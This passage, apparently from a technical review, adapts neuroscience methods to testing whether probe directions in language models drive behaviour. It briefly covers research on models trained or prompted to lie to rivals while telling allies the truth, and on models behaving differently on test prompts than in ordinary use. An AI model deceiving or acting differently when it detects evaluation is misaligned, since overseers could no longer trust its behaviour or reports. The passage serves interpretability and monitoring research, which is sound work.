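The probe may also be reading a copy of the input, because the prompt states the secret bit. In a second version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-trained probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes simple copying less likely. However, no model in this version lied reliably to rivals while telling allies the truth.

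Adding the direction that decoded truth perfectly to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. Jayabahu steered a model that lied because its prompt told it to. When the bit was 1, the rate of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 0.365 to 0.524 with the mixed-trained direction and from 0.161 to 0.929 with the ally-trained one. The mixed-trained direction therefore changed the answers less, even though it decoded the truth better.

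A reward-trained Qwen model did respond to the mixed-trained direction, and the rate reached 0.569, but only when the added vector was more than twice as long as a typical activation. Jayabahu also added the same vector on every trial, so a rise in truthful answers when the bit was 1 could mean that steering had biased the model towards answering 1 regardless of the bit's value.

Refitting the probe for each condition can mislead in a similar way. Across 14 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, probes refitted on each prompt's ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on its rival trials. A single probe, fitted on another prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Frozen probes can also do worse than refitted ones. When Jayabahu applied frozen probes to the version where the model had to infer the bit, one scored 0.282, while a refitted probe scored 1.000. Reporting both frozen and refitted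 scores makes it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the probe.

The best remedy for aliasing is training data in which the concept doesn't consistently vary with its likely correlates. Marks and Tegmark did this with statements about cities. In plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability Llama-2-70B gave to the text. In negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, so a probe trained on both kinds can't simply track probability. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, reduced accidental cues by writing pairs of sentences that followed the same template, with only one sentence in each pair expressing the concept, such as ambition.

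An evaluator with a fixed log cannot add examples, but can count how often each combination of the concept and a suspected correlate occurs. They can then check whether any combination, such as test prompts in casual language, is missing. Jayabahu's remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which an evaluator may not have if nobody has caught the model deceiving.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

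A probe can also achieve high accuracy by learning the task itself from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its activation. For a control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the tags had no linguistic meaning, a probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with which word.

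Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more complex probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising arbitrary labels.

Two papers question whether low selectivity is always caused by the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a single tag makes the control task unnatural, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had indicated that the method was highly selective. It therefore disputes the assumption that success on a control task must come from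 the probe and not from the network's representations.

More recent control tasks target specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into a model will lead to success. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that the labels still depend on position but on nothing else in the states. The real probes had higher AUROCs than the controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen. An evaluator could similarly shuffle the test and deployment labels among prompts with the same format.

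An untrained network provides a different baseline. Its weights are random, so any information a probe recovers from it was already available in the input. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's initial word representations through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. Training made little difference to accuracy, but selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that probes on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

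For evaluation awareness, the equivalent baseline would be a randomly initialised copy of the model run on the same prompts. If a probe on the copy's activations separates tests from ordinary use equally well, the original probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model learned to recognise evaluations. An evaluator with only a log cannot run this baseline, but can check how well simple features of the prompts separate the two groups, as Nguyen's group did with prompt length.

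## Testing whether the direction predicts behaviour case by case

After fitting a direction, investigators can check whether the projection onto it correlates with behaviour from case to case. Neuroscientists hold the stimulus fixed when they do this, so that differences in the stimulus cannot explain a correlation between activity and the decision.

### Choice probability

The stimulus has to be ambiguous or nearly so, because there is nothing to predict if the animal always gives the same answer. In a typical experiment, a monkey watches moving dots that have no overall direction but must still choose left or right, and the experimenter sorts the trials by choice. *Insights into decision making using choice probability* (Crapse and Basso, 2015) describes choice probability as a measure of how well an ideal observer could predict the choice from a neuron's firing rate. It is the probability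 that a random trial ending in the neuron's preferred choice had more spikes than a random trial ending in the other choice. It is therefore an AUROC with choices in place of concept labels, and 0.5 is again chance.

Suppose a neuron tuned to leftward motion fires 12, 15 and 17 spikes before three left choices, and 10, 13 and 14 before three right choices. The left trial has more spikes in seven of the nine possible pairs of a left and a right trial, so the choice probability is 7/9, or 0.78.

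Real values are usually much lower. Parker (2013), in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, gives 0.55 as a typical average, although some studies found values between 0.67 and 0.75. He considers the test weak but treats passing it as a minimal requirement. If a neuron's fluctuations don't correlate with the decision, he sees no reason to investigate its role further.

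### Choice correlation and readout weights

Choice correlation is a closely related measure with simpler mathematics. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, assume that the brain estimates the stimulus by adding up the responses of N neurons, r₁ to r_N, with weights w₁ to w_N. These readout weights belong to the brain, unlike the weights of an investigator's probe. A neuron's choice correlation is the correlation between its response and the brain's estimate over repeated trials with the same stimulus. For all the neurons at once, it is

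C = S⁻¹Σw / √(wᵀΣw)

C is the list of N choice correlations, and w is the column of readout weights (wᵀ is the same list as a row). Σ is the covariance matrix of the responses with the stimulus fixed, so it describes only their noise. Σw gives each neuron's covariance with the brain's estimate, and the square root of wᵀΣw is the standard deviation of that estimate. S is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' standard deviations, so S⁻¹ divides each covariance by that neuron's standard deviation.

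Experimenters see only the final choice, not the estimate behind it. When the choice is between two options, the correlation they measure is about 0.8 times the value in the formula.

Haufe and colleagues also used the product Σw to convert a decoder's weights into a pattern showing where its signal appears. Choice correlations are such a pattern for the brain's own decoder, and treating them as weights can mislead in the same way.

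Take two neurons, each with variance 1, whose noise has a correlation of 0.6. If the brain reads only the first, then w = (1, 0) and Σw = (1, 0.6). The estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so the choice correlations are 1 and 0.6. The second neuron has no effect on the decision, yet it has a choice correlation of 0.6 because it shares noise with a neuron that does. Other readouts of the same pair give different results:

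| Readout weights | Choice correlation of neuron 1 | Choice correlation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| (1, 1) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (1, −0.6) | 0.80 | 0.00 |

With weights of (1, −0.6), the brain uses the second neuron to cancel noise in the first, and the second neuron's choice correlation is zero. These weights give the best readout when only the first neuron responds to the stimulus. Parker's minimal requirement would therefore exclude a neuron that the brain uses, though only when the cancellation is exact.

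If an investigator knows the whole covariance matrix, the formula can be inverted:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹SC

For the first row of the table, Σ⁻¹ is (1/0.64) times a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.6 elsewhere. Applying it to (1, 0.6) gives (1 − 0.36, −0.6 + 0.6) / 0.64 = (1, 0), the true weights. *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* (Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2013) derives the relationship between choice probabilities, readout weights and shared noise, and shows how to infer the weights from measurable quantities.

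The inversion fails if the electrode missed the first neuron. The investigator then has only the second neuron, with variance 1 and a choice correlation of 0.6, and the formula gives it a positive weight although its true weight is zero. Errors in the covariance matrix cause a similar problem. If the investigator estimates the noise correlation as 0.5 instead of 0.6, the formula gives the second neuron one seventh of the first neuron's weight. A covariance matrix for 100 neurons has 5,050 distinct entries to estimate, and one for 1,000 neurons has 500,500. Lakshminarasimhan's group call measuring the covariance matrix "a notoriously challenging task".

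In large populations, shared noise can almost completely hide the difference between neurons that the brain reads and those it ignores. Parker puts the number of neurons in a column-sized piece of cortex at 100,000 to 150,000. Suppose the brain adds up the activity of 100,000 neurons with equal weights and equal variances. If their noise were independent, each would have a choice correlation of 1/√100,000, or about 0.003, which no experiment could detect. Parker cites measured noise correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 between neurons in one motion task. If every pair had a correlation of 0.15, each neuron's choice correlation would be about 0.39. But a neuron outside the sum would also have a choice correlation of about 0.39 if its noise were equally correlated with that of the neurons in the sum.

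### Testing for an optimal readout

Researchers don't need to measure the noise covariance to test whether the brain's weights are optimal. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* gives the intuition that if an animal reads its neurons efficiently, the neurons that carry more information should correlate more strongly with its choices.

Let f′ list how much each neuron's average response changes per unit of stimulus. The best linear readout has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′. When these go into the formula for choice correlation, Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel in the numerator, leaving

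C_k = θ / θ_k

Here θ is the behavioural threshold, the difference between two stimuli at which the animal can tell them apart 68% of the time. The neuron's threshold, θ_k, is the difference at which an observer could tell them apart equally well using that neuron alone. It equals the neuron's standard deviation divided by its entry in f′.

Typical numbers come from *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis, 2014), in which monkeys judged whether they were moving slightly to the left or right of straight ahead. The monkeys' average threshold was 2.03° when they relied on the vestibular sense (the inner ear's sense of motion) and 2.12° when they relied on visual motion. For 30 neurons in MSTd, a visual area that responds to self-motion, the average thresholds were 7.1° and 5.5° respectively. Under an optimal readout,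 a neuron with these thresholds should have a choice correlation of 2.03/7.1 = 0.29 in the vestibular task and 2.12/5.5 = 0.39 in the visual one.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues plotted measured choice correlations against the predicted ones in the same kind of task. An optimal readout gives a slope of 1. For 129 MSTd neurons, the slopes were 1.11 (vestibular) and 1.24 (visual), neither significantly different from 1. For 88 neurons in another area, VIP, they were 2.37 and 1.98, so these neurons predicted the monkeys' choices about twice as strongly as an optimal readout allows. Yet VIP does not appear to influence the behaviour, according to Pitkow (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*

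A slope far from 1 is not enough to determine what the brain is doing instead. Lakshminarasimhan's group inferred the relative weights of the two areas under two models of the noise. In the first, each additional neuron adds new information, and the inferred weight of MSTd was 0.8 times that of VIP. In the second, neurons share noise that is indistinguishable from a change in the stimulus, so adding neurons eventually stops helping, and the inferred weight of MSTd was 14 times that of VIP. Relative to the optimum, the brain gave VIP too much weight under the first model and too little under the second. Both models could account for the effects of inactivating each area.

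Passing the test also doesn't show that the brain uses a particular neuron. In the two-neuron example with weights (1, 0), suppose the second neuron is 60% as sensitive to the stimulus as the first. If the first has a threshold of 1, the second has a threshold of 1/0.6 = 1.67. The brain's estimate depends only on the first neuron, so the behavioural threshold is also 1. The test predicts a choice correlation of 1/1.67 = 0.6 for the second neuron, which matches its actual choice correlation. The second neuron passes despite having a weight of zero because ignoring it is optimal in this case.

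### Readout, shared noise or feedback

Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about what causes choice correlations. They may arise because the brain selectively reads certain neurons, because unread neurons share noise with the ones it reads, or because signals from the decision feed back to sensory areas. Haefner and colleagues settled part of the dispute by showing mathematically that readout weights and shared noise jointly determine choice probabilities, but their result does not establish how much each contributes in a given brain area.

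In one of Gu and colleagues' simulations, 500 neurons drove a decision and another 500 had zero weight in it. The second group still had choice probabilities different from 0.5 whenever its noise correlated with the first group's.

They then examined "opposite cells", MSTd neurons that prefer leftward movement in one sense (vestibular or visual) and rightward movement in the other. In both the vestibular and visual tasks, these cells tend to fire more when the monkey chooses the direction they prefer in the vestibular task, even though they prefer the opposite direction in the visual task. Selective readout can explain this if the brain always treats an opposite cell's firing as evidence for its vestibular preference. Shared noise can also explain it, if opposite cells share noise with neurons that have the same vestibular preference.

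Recordings from 127 pairs of MSTd neurons favoured selective readout, because the noise two neurons shared depended on how similar both their visual and their vestibular preferences were. The monkeys' behaviour also favoured it. Their visual and vestibular thresholds were nearly equal, whereas the shared-noise model predicted a much lower threshold for visual judgements (1.24°) than for vestibular ones (2.16°). The selective model predicted 2.40° and 2.33° respectively, although it had a free parameter for how much weight opposite cells received. When Gu and colleagues combined selective weights with noise that depended on vestibular preferences alone, the weights made little difference to the choice probabilities.

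A later experiment gave evidence against the selective account. Macke and Nienborg (2019), in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex*, describe how Yu and Gu electrically stimulated sites in MST during the visual task. At sites where activity correlated negatively with choice, stimulation biased the monkeys' choices towards the neurons' preferred visual direction, the reverse of what the selective model had predicted. The conclusion depends on whether these were opposite cells and whether electrical stimulation resembles natural activity, but Macke and Nienborg take the result as a warning that choice signals can lead researchers to infer the wrong readout even for neurons that do affect the decision.

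*Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron’s causal effect* (Nienborg and Cumming, 2009) provides evidence for feedback. Nienborg and Cumming recorded 76 neurons in V2, an early visual area, while two monkeys judged whether a pattern of dots was nearer or farther than a reference. The depth of the pattern changed at random on every video frame for two seconds, so the researchers could work out how much each moment of the stimulus influenced the final choice.

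Early frames influenced the choice most, and later frames influenced it less. If choice probability came only from neural noise affecting the decision, it should have declined too, since late noise would matter less. Instead, it levelled off after about half a second. Choice probability also fell when a large reward was on offer, even though the monkeys then made more use of the stimulus. It should have risen if the neurons were driving the decision. Neurons also responded about 16% more strongly to the same depths on trials that ended in their preferred choice, which resembles the effect of attention.

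Nienborg and Cumming conclude that feedback from elsewhere in the brain, such as signals reflecting an expectation or a decision already under way, contributes to choice-related activity. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex pattern of shared noise might explain their data without feedback. Sensory neurons that receive feedback may still be used in the decision. In models that Macke and Nienborg review, they keep affecting it until the animal commits to a choice. In these models, choice signals early in a trial reflect a cause of the decision, and those after commitment reflect its consequences.

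The time course of choice signals can help to separate a contribution to the decision from feedback, and the answer may differ between areas. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports that, in one monkey viewing textures, choice signals in V2 began early and stayed roughly constant, which is compatible with an early contribution to the decision. The time course in V1, the preceding area, suggested feedback.

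The design of the task can also exclude some hidden common causes, such as the animal's alertness. When a monkey has to detect a faint stimulus, alertness could both raise the activity of all neurons and make the monkey more likely to report the stimulus. Macke and Nienborg consider this explanation unlikely when the monkey chooses between two directions, because alertness would have to correlate with left choices for neurons that prefer left and with right choices for neurons that prefer right.

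### Matched prompts in a language model

A language model's activations at the end of a prompt are the same on every run, so repeating the prompt produces no variation to compare with behaviour. The nearest substitute is a group of prompts that share the concept and the task but differ in incidental wording. The investigator then checks, within each group, whether the projection onto the direction predicts what the model does.

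How the prompts are grouped can change the result. Suppose a log has ten test prompts with an average projection of 5 and ten ordinary prompts with an average of 0. The model refuses eight of the test prompts and two of the ordinary ones. Within each type, the average projection is the same for refused and answered prompts. If the investigator pools all 20 prompts, the average is 4 for refusals (8 × 5 + 2 × 0, divided by 10) and 1 for answers. This difference of 3 arises entirely because test prompts have higher projections and the model refuses them more often, for whatever reason.

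When the task has right answers, the investigator can run an error-matched analysis, which compares correct with incorrect answers while holding the true answer fixed. This resembles the comparison in the lateral occipital cortex, where researchers could decode an object's category only on trials that people got right. Suppose a model has to pick the larger of two quantities, and the direction stands for "the first is larger". Across 200 wordings of problems in which the first is larger, the model answers 150 correctly, with an average projection of 2.0, and 50 incorrectly, with an average of 1.2. If the projections in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC for correct against incorrect answers is 0.71.

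The true answer is the same in all 200 cases, so it cannot produce this difference. Harder wording might produce it by lowering the projection and separately making the model more likely to fail. Following the argument about alertness, a partial check is to repeat the analysis on problems where the second quantity is larger. If the model uses the direction, the projection should now be higher on errors than on correct answers. A factor that lowers the projection on difficult prompts, such as length, would make it lower on errors in both sets. But a confusing prompt might weaken every signal in the model and move the projection towards the middle, which would produce the expected reversal even if the model never used the direction.

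The training set for the direction needs to include problems that the model got wrong. If it includes only problems that the model answered correctly, it has the same aliasing problem as the ally trials in Jayabahu's game, and the direction may predict errors only because it tracks the model's choice. The investigator should also fit the direction on separate prompts, because a direction chosen for its ability to predict these errors will appear to predict them. Even then, the part of the projection that carries the concept may not be the part that predicts the answer. Intersection information is meant to capture this distinction.

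Inferring weights from choice correlations is more promising in a model than in a brain, because a complete log records every unit in the layer. The investigator would regress the model's behaviour on the whole activation within matched prompts and see how much weight falls along the direction. However, a layer with 4,096 units has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, so the regression needs a very large number of prompts or a strong penalty. If two signals always agree across the prompts, like a and b in systems A and B, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the weights have no unique solution. The problem of the missing neuron also returns if the log covers only the last token, because activations at earlier tokens go unrecorded.

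### Repeated samples and text already written

Running the same prompt many times still helps because it measures the behaviour more precisely than a single reply, which shows only whether the model refused once. If the model refuses 60 times in 100 runs, its estimated refusal rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The investigator can then relate such rates to the projections of matched prompts. When the first word of the reply determines whether the model refuses, the investigator can compute the rate directly from the log-probabilities.

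Measuring at the end of the prompt also avoids the feedback problem, because a decision formed in later layers cannot change a projection in an earlier layer.

Once the model starts writing, the projection varies between runs only because the sampled text varies. Suppose the model writes out its reasoning on a physics problem in 100 runs. Its opening sentence states the correct formula in 50 runs and a wrong formula in the other 50, with otherwise identical wording. Immediately after that sentence, the projection onto a direction for confidence is 3 in the runs with the correct formula and 1 in the runs with the wrong one. The model then answers correctly in 45 of the runs with the correct formula and 5 of the runs with the wrong one.

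Across the 100 runs, the projection predicts correct answers with an AUROC of 0.90. But the model may be applying whichever formula it has written, without using the confidence direction. The formula would then influence both the projection and the answer. The log contains the full formula, but holding the text fixed would also fix the projection, leaving no variation in it to compare with the answers.

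An evaluator who can supply the opening text can control for whether it states the correct formula. They can write many openings that all state the formula in different words, record the projection after each, and sample 100 continuations from each. If the success rate rises with the projection across these openings, the formula itself cannot explain the relationship, though some other effect of the wording still could.

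The same resampling can show when the model has effectively committed to an answer, which allows a comparison over time like Nienborg and Cumming's. At several points in a reply, the evaluator samples continuations and records how often they reach the same answer. If the projection predicts the outcome only once nearly all continuations agree, it probably reflects an answer that the text already implies. If it predicts the outcome while continuations are still evenly split, it is more plausible that the direction influences the answer. An evaluator who has only a fixed log cannot resample, and can only group replies by what they have said so far and compare projections within each group. This controls only for differences in content that the evaluator has thought to look for.

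## Measuring how much of the decoded information reaches behaviour

A neural signal can carry information about a concept and also predict behaviour, even if the behaviour doesn't depend on that information. *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two neurons that both fire earlier when an animal sees green than when it sees blue, so the sum of their firing times indicates the colour. If the downstream circuit has no information about when the stimulus appeared, it can use only the difference between the two times, which is unrelated to colour. The pair then carries information about both the colour and the animal's choice, but doesn't help the animal tell the colours apart.

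Panzeri and colleagues propose that the neural code should include only the features of neural activity that carry information about the stimulus and whose information the animal uses to choose its behaviour. They call information that meets both conditions "intersection information". Averages over many trials are not enough to measure it, because a neuron's accuracy and the animal's accuracy may both fall as a task gets harder, even if the animal relies on some other signal.

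One simple measure is the percentage of trials on which both the stimulus decoded from the neural response and the animal's choice are correct. If each is correct on 90% of trials and their errors are unrelated, both will be correct on 81%. A higher figure means that the animal is more likely to choose correctly when the decoded stimulus is correct.

### From mutual information to intersection information

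The result of this count depends on which decoder the researcher picks. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, avoid that by using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers every combination of values. Mutual information is zero for independent variables and 1 bit for two variables that always match and take two equally likely values. If they match on only 90% of trials, it is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits.

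Let S be the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice. The conditional information I(R; C | S) is the mutual information between response and choice among trials with the same stimulus, averaged over stimuli. It is the counterpart of choice correlation in information theory. Intersection information takes four steps:

1. Sort the responses into a few bins and count trials to estimate p(s, r, c), the probability of each combination of stimulus, response and choice.
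2. Find the information about the choice that the stimulus and response share. To do this, consider every joint distribution q that keeps the observed stimulus–choice and response–choice tables. For each one, calculate I_q(S; R) − I_q(S; R | C), and keep the largest value.
3. Find the information about the stimulus that the response and choice share. Here q keeps the observed response–stimulus and choice–stimulus tables, and the quantity to maximise is I_q(R; C) − I_q(R; C | S).
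4. Take the smaller of the two results.

The searches in steps 2 and 3 use one of several proposed definitions of shared information. The final result can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables.

Step 4 is necessary because two unrelated variables can still share information about a third. Suppose a neuron reflects a bias that is present on a random half of trials. When the bias is present, the animal always chooses option 1, and otherwise it chooses correctly. The neuron carries no information about the stimulus, but step 2 gives 0.31 bits because the stimulus and the bias each help predict the choice. Step 3 gives zero, so the intersection information is zero.

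### A driver, a bystander and an unread copy

Three hypothetical neural responses in a task with two equally likely stimuli each match the stimulus on 90% of trials, and in each case the animal chooses correctly on 90%.

- The driver determines the choice, so the animal makes a mistake exactly when the response is wrong.
- The bystander carries the stimulus, but another signal determines the choice. The errors of the two are independent, so the response says nothing about the choice once the stimulus is fixed.
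- The unread copy duplicates the signal that determines the choice, including its errors, but nothing downstream reads the copy.

| | Driver | Bystander | Unread copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response and choice both right | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Only the response right | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Only the choice right | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Intersection information (bits) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
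| Conditional information (bits) | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

For the driver, response and choice are identical, so both searches give the mutual information between stimulus and response, which is 0.53 bits. Response and choice still vary together when the stimulus is fixed. Both are right on 90% of trials and wrong on the other 10%, which gives 0.47 bits of conditional information.

The bystander's response agrees with the choice on 82% of trials (81% both right plus 1% both wrong), so their mutual information is 0.32 bits. The expression in step 2 can be rewritten as I_q(R; C) − I_q(R; C | S). The first term is fixed at 0.32 bits and the second can't be negative, so the expression can't exceed 0.32 bits. It reaches that maximum in the observed data, where the second term is zero. In step 3, the response and the choice have the same joint table with the stimulus, so one permitted distribution makes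 them equal on every trial, and the maximum is 0.53 bits. The smaller of the two maxima is 0.32 bits.

A positive value of intersection information therefore doesn't distinguish a driver from a bystander, but conditional information does. The simpler count of trials also distinguishes them, because the bystander's 81% is exactly the chance level. An investigator can estimate a chance level for intersection information too, by shuffling responses among trials with the same stimulus. Shuffling lowers the driver's value from 0.53 to 0.32 and leaves the bystander's unchanged.

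Conditional information has a different weakness, which is that it gives 0.5 bits for the neuron that reflects a bias, although that neuron carries no information about the stimulus. Intersection information excludes this neuron. Using both measures rules out the bystander and the bias, but neither measure separates the driver from the unread copy, since their tables are the same. Panzeri and colleagues point out that an experimenter can distinguish these two by setting the neural response directly, because the choice will follow only the driver. Recording more signals helps if they aren't exact duplicates. When two features carry complementary information and the brain reads both, their joint intersection information is higher than that of either alone.

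A single neuron can contribute to a task even if its own intersection information is zero. In the earlier two-neuron example, the brain used a neuron that didn't respond to the stimulus to cancel noise in another. The first neuron has no intersection information of its own, but the animal would perform worse without it. Its contribution appears only when the investigator analyses the two neurons together. Pica and colleagues' claim that a feature with zero intersection information can't contribute to performing the task is therefore too strong for single neurons.

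### Estimating the measure from limited trials

Real neurons carry far less information than these examples. Pica and colleagues analysed 299 neurons in the somatosensory cortex of rats that judged textures with their whiskers and were right 76.9% of the time. They compared each neuron's firing rate with the millisecond timing of its spikes. On average, both carried about 0.009 bits about the texture, but intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing (about 80% of its stimulus information) and 0.003 bits for rate (about 30%). They conclude that the brain reads timing more efficiently than rate.

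The bystander is a baseline for these percentages. If the two textures are equally common and the rat is equally accurate on both, a weakly informative bystander's intersection information is about (2 × 0.769 − 1)² = 29% of its stimulus information. The result for rate is therefore about what we would expect from a signal with no further link to the choice, whereas the result for timing is far higher.

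Such small values are hard to estimate because chance patterns in a limited number of trials look like information. For two unrelated variables with m and k possible values, N trials give a spurious mutual information of about

(m − 1)(k − 1) / (2N ln 2)

With two stimuli, three response bins and 100 trials, the sampling bias is 0.014 bits, more than the rat neurons carried about texture. Pica and colleagues corrected for this bias by extrapolating to an unlimited number of trials. Another correction subtracts the information that remains after shuffling the trials.

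The problem grows quickly with the number of neurons. Ten neurons with three bins each have 59,049 possible joint responses, so most would never occur in an experiment. In *MINT*, a software toolbox for such analyses, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) recommend direct counting for at most two or three neurons. For larger groups, they first compress the activity with a decoder, which loses some information. For single neurons in their data, direct counting gave values about 20% higher than with the decoder.

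They demonstrated the toolbox on recordings from the auditory cortex of mice discriminating tones, with 20 neurons in each of 12 fields of view. For single neurons, intersection information was about 90% of stimulus information. By the bystander calculation, neurons with no further link to the choice would reach 90% only if the mice were right on about 97% of trials. The 90% figure may not be typical, because the neurons came from a set that other researchers had selected for carrying task-relevant information. Pica and colleagues had found only 24% in the auditory cortex of mice judging where a sound came from, compared with 73% in the posterior parietal cortex, which links sensation to movement.

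Lorenz and colleagues then estimated how many neurons would be enough to account for the mice's performance. They got about 23 using stimulus information alone and about 34 using intersection information, which is higher because the animals did not use everything the neurons carried. Both numbers are extrapolations from fitted curves, because no group had more than 20 neurons. For most pairs of neurons, the boundary that best separated the tones was slightly misaligned with the boundary that best separated the choices, which fits a readout that is efficient but not optimal.

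### Classifying neurons by what they predict

*Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity* (Khosravi, Francis and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of the whole recorded network instead of counting joint responses. The method is based on Granger causality, in which one variable "causes" another only in the sense that including it significantly improves predictions of the other.

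A neuron gets the label "stimulus" if the stimulus improves predictions of its activity, and "behaviour" if its activity improves predictions of the animal's response beyond what the other recorded neurons provide. An "intersection" neuron must meet both conditions, and adding the animal's response must not significantly improve predictions of the stimulus from the neuron's activity.

The extra condition would exclude the bystander, because the bystander's errors are independent of the animal's and the choice therefore adds information about the stimulus. The condition would not exclude the unread copy if the signal that drives the choice went unrecorded. It could also wrongly exclude a neuron that drives the choice together with many others, since the choice would then contain their information about the stimulus as well. With few trials, the test might miss this added information and give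 the neuron the label anyway, so the labels can depend on the amount of data.

Khosravi and colleagues first tested the method on ten simulated networks of ten neurons, with 50 trials each. It found every neuron of each type with few false alarms. It still identified most stimulus and intersection neurons when they recorded only ten of the 50 neurons in a larger simulated network.

Khosravi and colleagues then analysed ten experiments in which mice learned to lick after low tones and to refrain after high ones. They used ten auditory cortex neurons and 50 trials from each experiment. The activity of intersection neurons differed between correct and incorrect trials throughout the period after the tone. Neurons that met the stimulus and behaviour conditions but not the extra condition differed only briefly, mostly before the tone began. They take this as evidence that a neuron can encode the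 stimulus and predict behaviour without linking the two.

The lasting difference appeared only when the mice licked. Correct licks followed low tones and incorrect licks followed high ones, so the tone varied in this comparison even though the response was the same. The neurons may therefore have kept responding to the tone without contributing to the decision. Khosravi and colleagues say that confirming a causal role will require methods such as targeted stimulation with light.

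Their method's main advantage is that it needs fewer trials. The required number grows in proportion to the number of neurons and time lags in the model, whereas for direct counting it grows exponentially with the number of neurons and time points. But the method relies on a specific model of how neurons interact, in which their underlying activities influence each other linearly and in a fixed way.

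### Stimulus and choice in a language model

The same calculation applies to a language model, with each prompt as a trial. The concept label replaces the stimulus, the projection sorted into bins replaces the neural response, and the model's reply replaces the choice. If the task is to pick the larger of two quantities, S is which quantity is larger and C is which one the model picks. In an evaluator's log, S could be whether a prompt is a test and C whether the model refuses.

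S has to be the concept label, not the prompt. A prompt fixes the projection, so if S were the prompt, conditional information would be zero for every direction, including those the model uses, and intersection information would equal the mutual information between projection and reply. When S is the concept label, the projection varies with the wording, as it does among matched prompts. Wording could then be a hidden common cause of the projection and the reply, which could account for any positive conditional information.

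When a direction decodes very well, it can be impossible to tell whether the model uses it. In the earlier log, the model refused eight of ten test prompts and two of ten ordinary ones. If every test prompt falls in a high bin of the projection and every ordinary prompt in a low bin, intersection information is 0.28 bits. This is the maximum possible, because it equals the mutual information between the label and refusal. Any other direction that separated the prompts perfectly would get the same score, whether or not the model used it. Conditional information is zero because the binned projection doesn't vary within either group, so the zero isn't evidence against use. The evaluator needs prompts whose projections overlap between the two groups, or finer bins if the projection varies within each group.

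Pica and colleagues describe a more general setting in which their measure gives the information that passes through one of two parallel channels. This setting assumes that each channel receives a separate, independent part of the input. A language model that copies the same concept into several directions would violate this assumption.

Sampling bias is less of a problem here than in brain recordings, because the projection is already a single number and a log may contain thousands of prompts. With two labels, three bins and 3,000 prompts, the spurious mutual information is about 0.0005 bits. Repeating a prompt doesn't reduce the bias in the same way, because it adds replies but no new projections. A log with 100 runs of each of 30 prompts has 3,000 replies but only 30 projections.

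## Changing the inputs instead of the activations

In a fixed log, the wording of a prompt can always be a hidden common cause of both the projection and the reply. An investigator who can choose inputs can get around this by changing one attribute of a prompt and running the model on both the original and the edited copy, which is called a counterfactual input. The model and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so the edit must have caused any difference in the projection or in the probability of refusal.

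Changing the input identifies the effects of that change on the projection and on the output. It does not establish that the change in the projection caused the change in the output, because the edit may also affect the output through a path that bypasses the projection.

### Minimal pairs and conflicting cues

Two inputs that differ in one attribute form a minimal pair, a term from linguistics. Heidari's group fitted their direction to pairs of this kind. To test a direction, the investigator needs new pairs, and has to vary the concept and its suspected correlates independently. With one concept and one correlate, that means writing all four combinations. Suppose an evaluator does this for test status and layout and gets these averages:

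| Prompt | Projection | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Real request, casual layout | 0 | −3 |
| Real request, exam layout | 4 | −1 |
| Test, casual layout | 2 | 0 |
| Test, exam layout | 6 | 2 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of refusing and the probability of not refusing, so log-odds of −3 mean about a 5% chance of refusal and log-odds of 2 mean about 88%. Switching to an exam layout raises the projection by 4 and the log-odds by 2. Turning a real request into a test raises the projection by 2 and the log-odds by 3. The direction separates tests from real requests, but changing the layout moves the projection twice as much.

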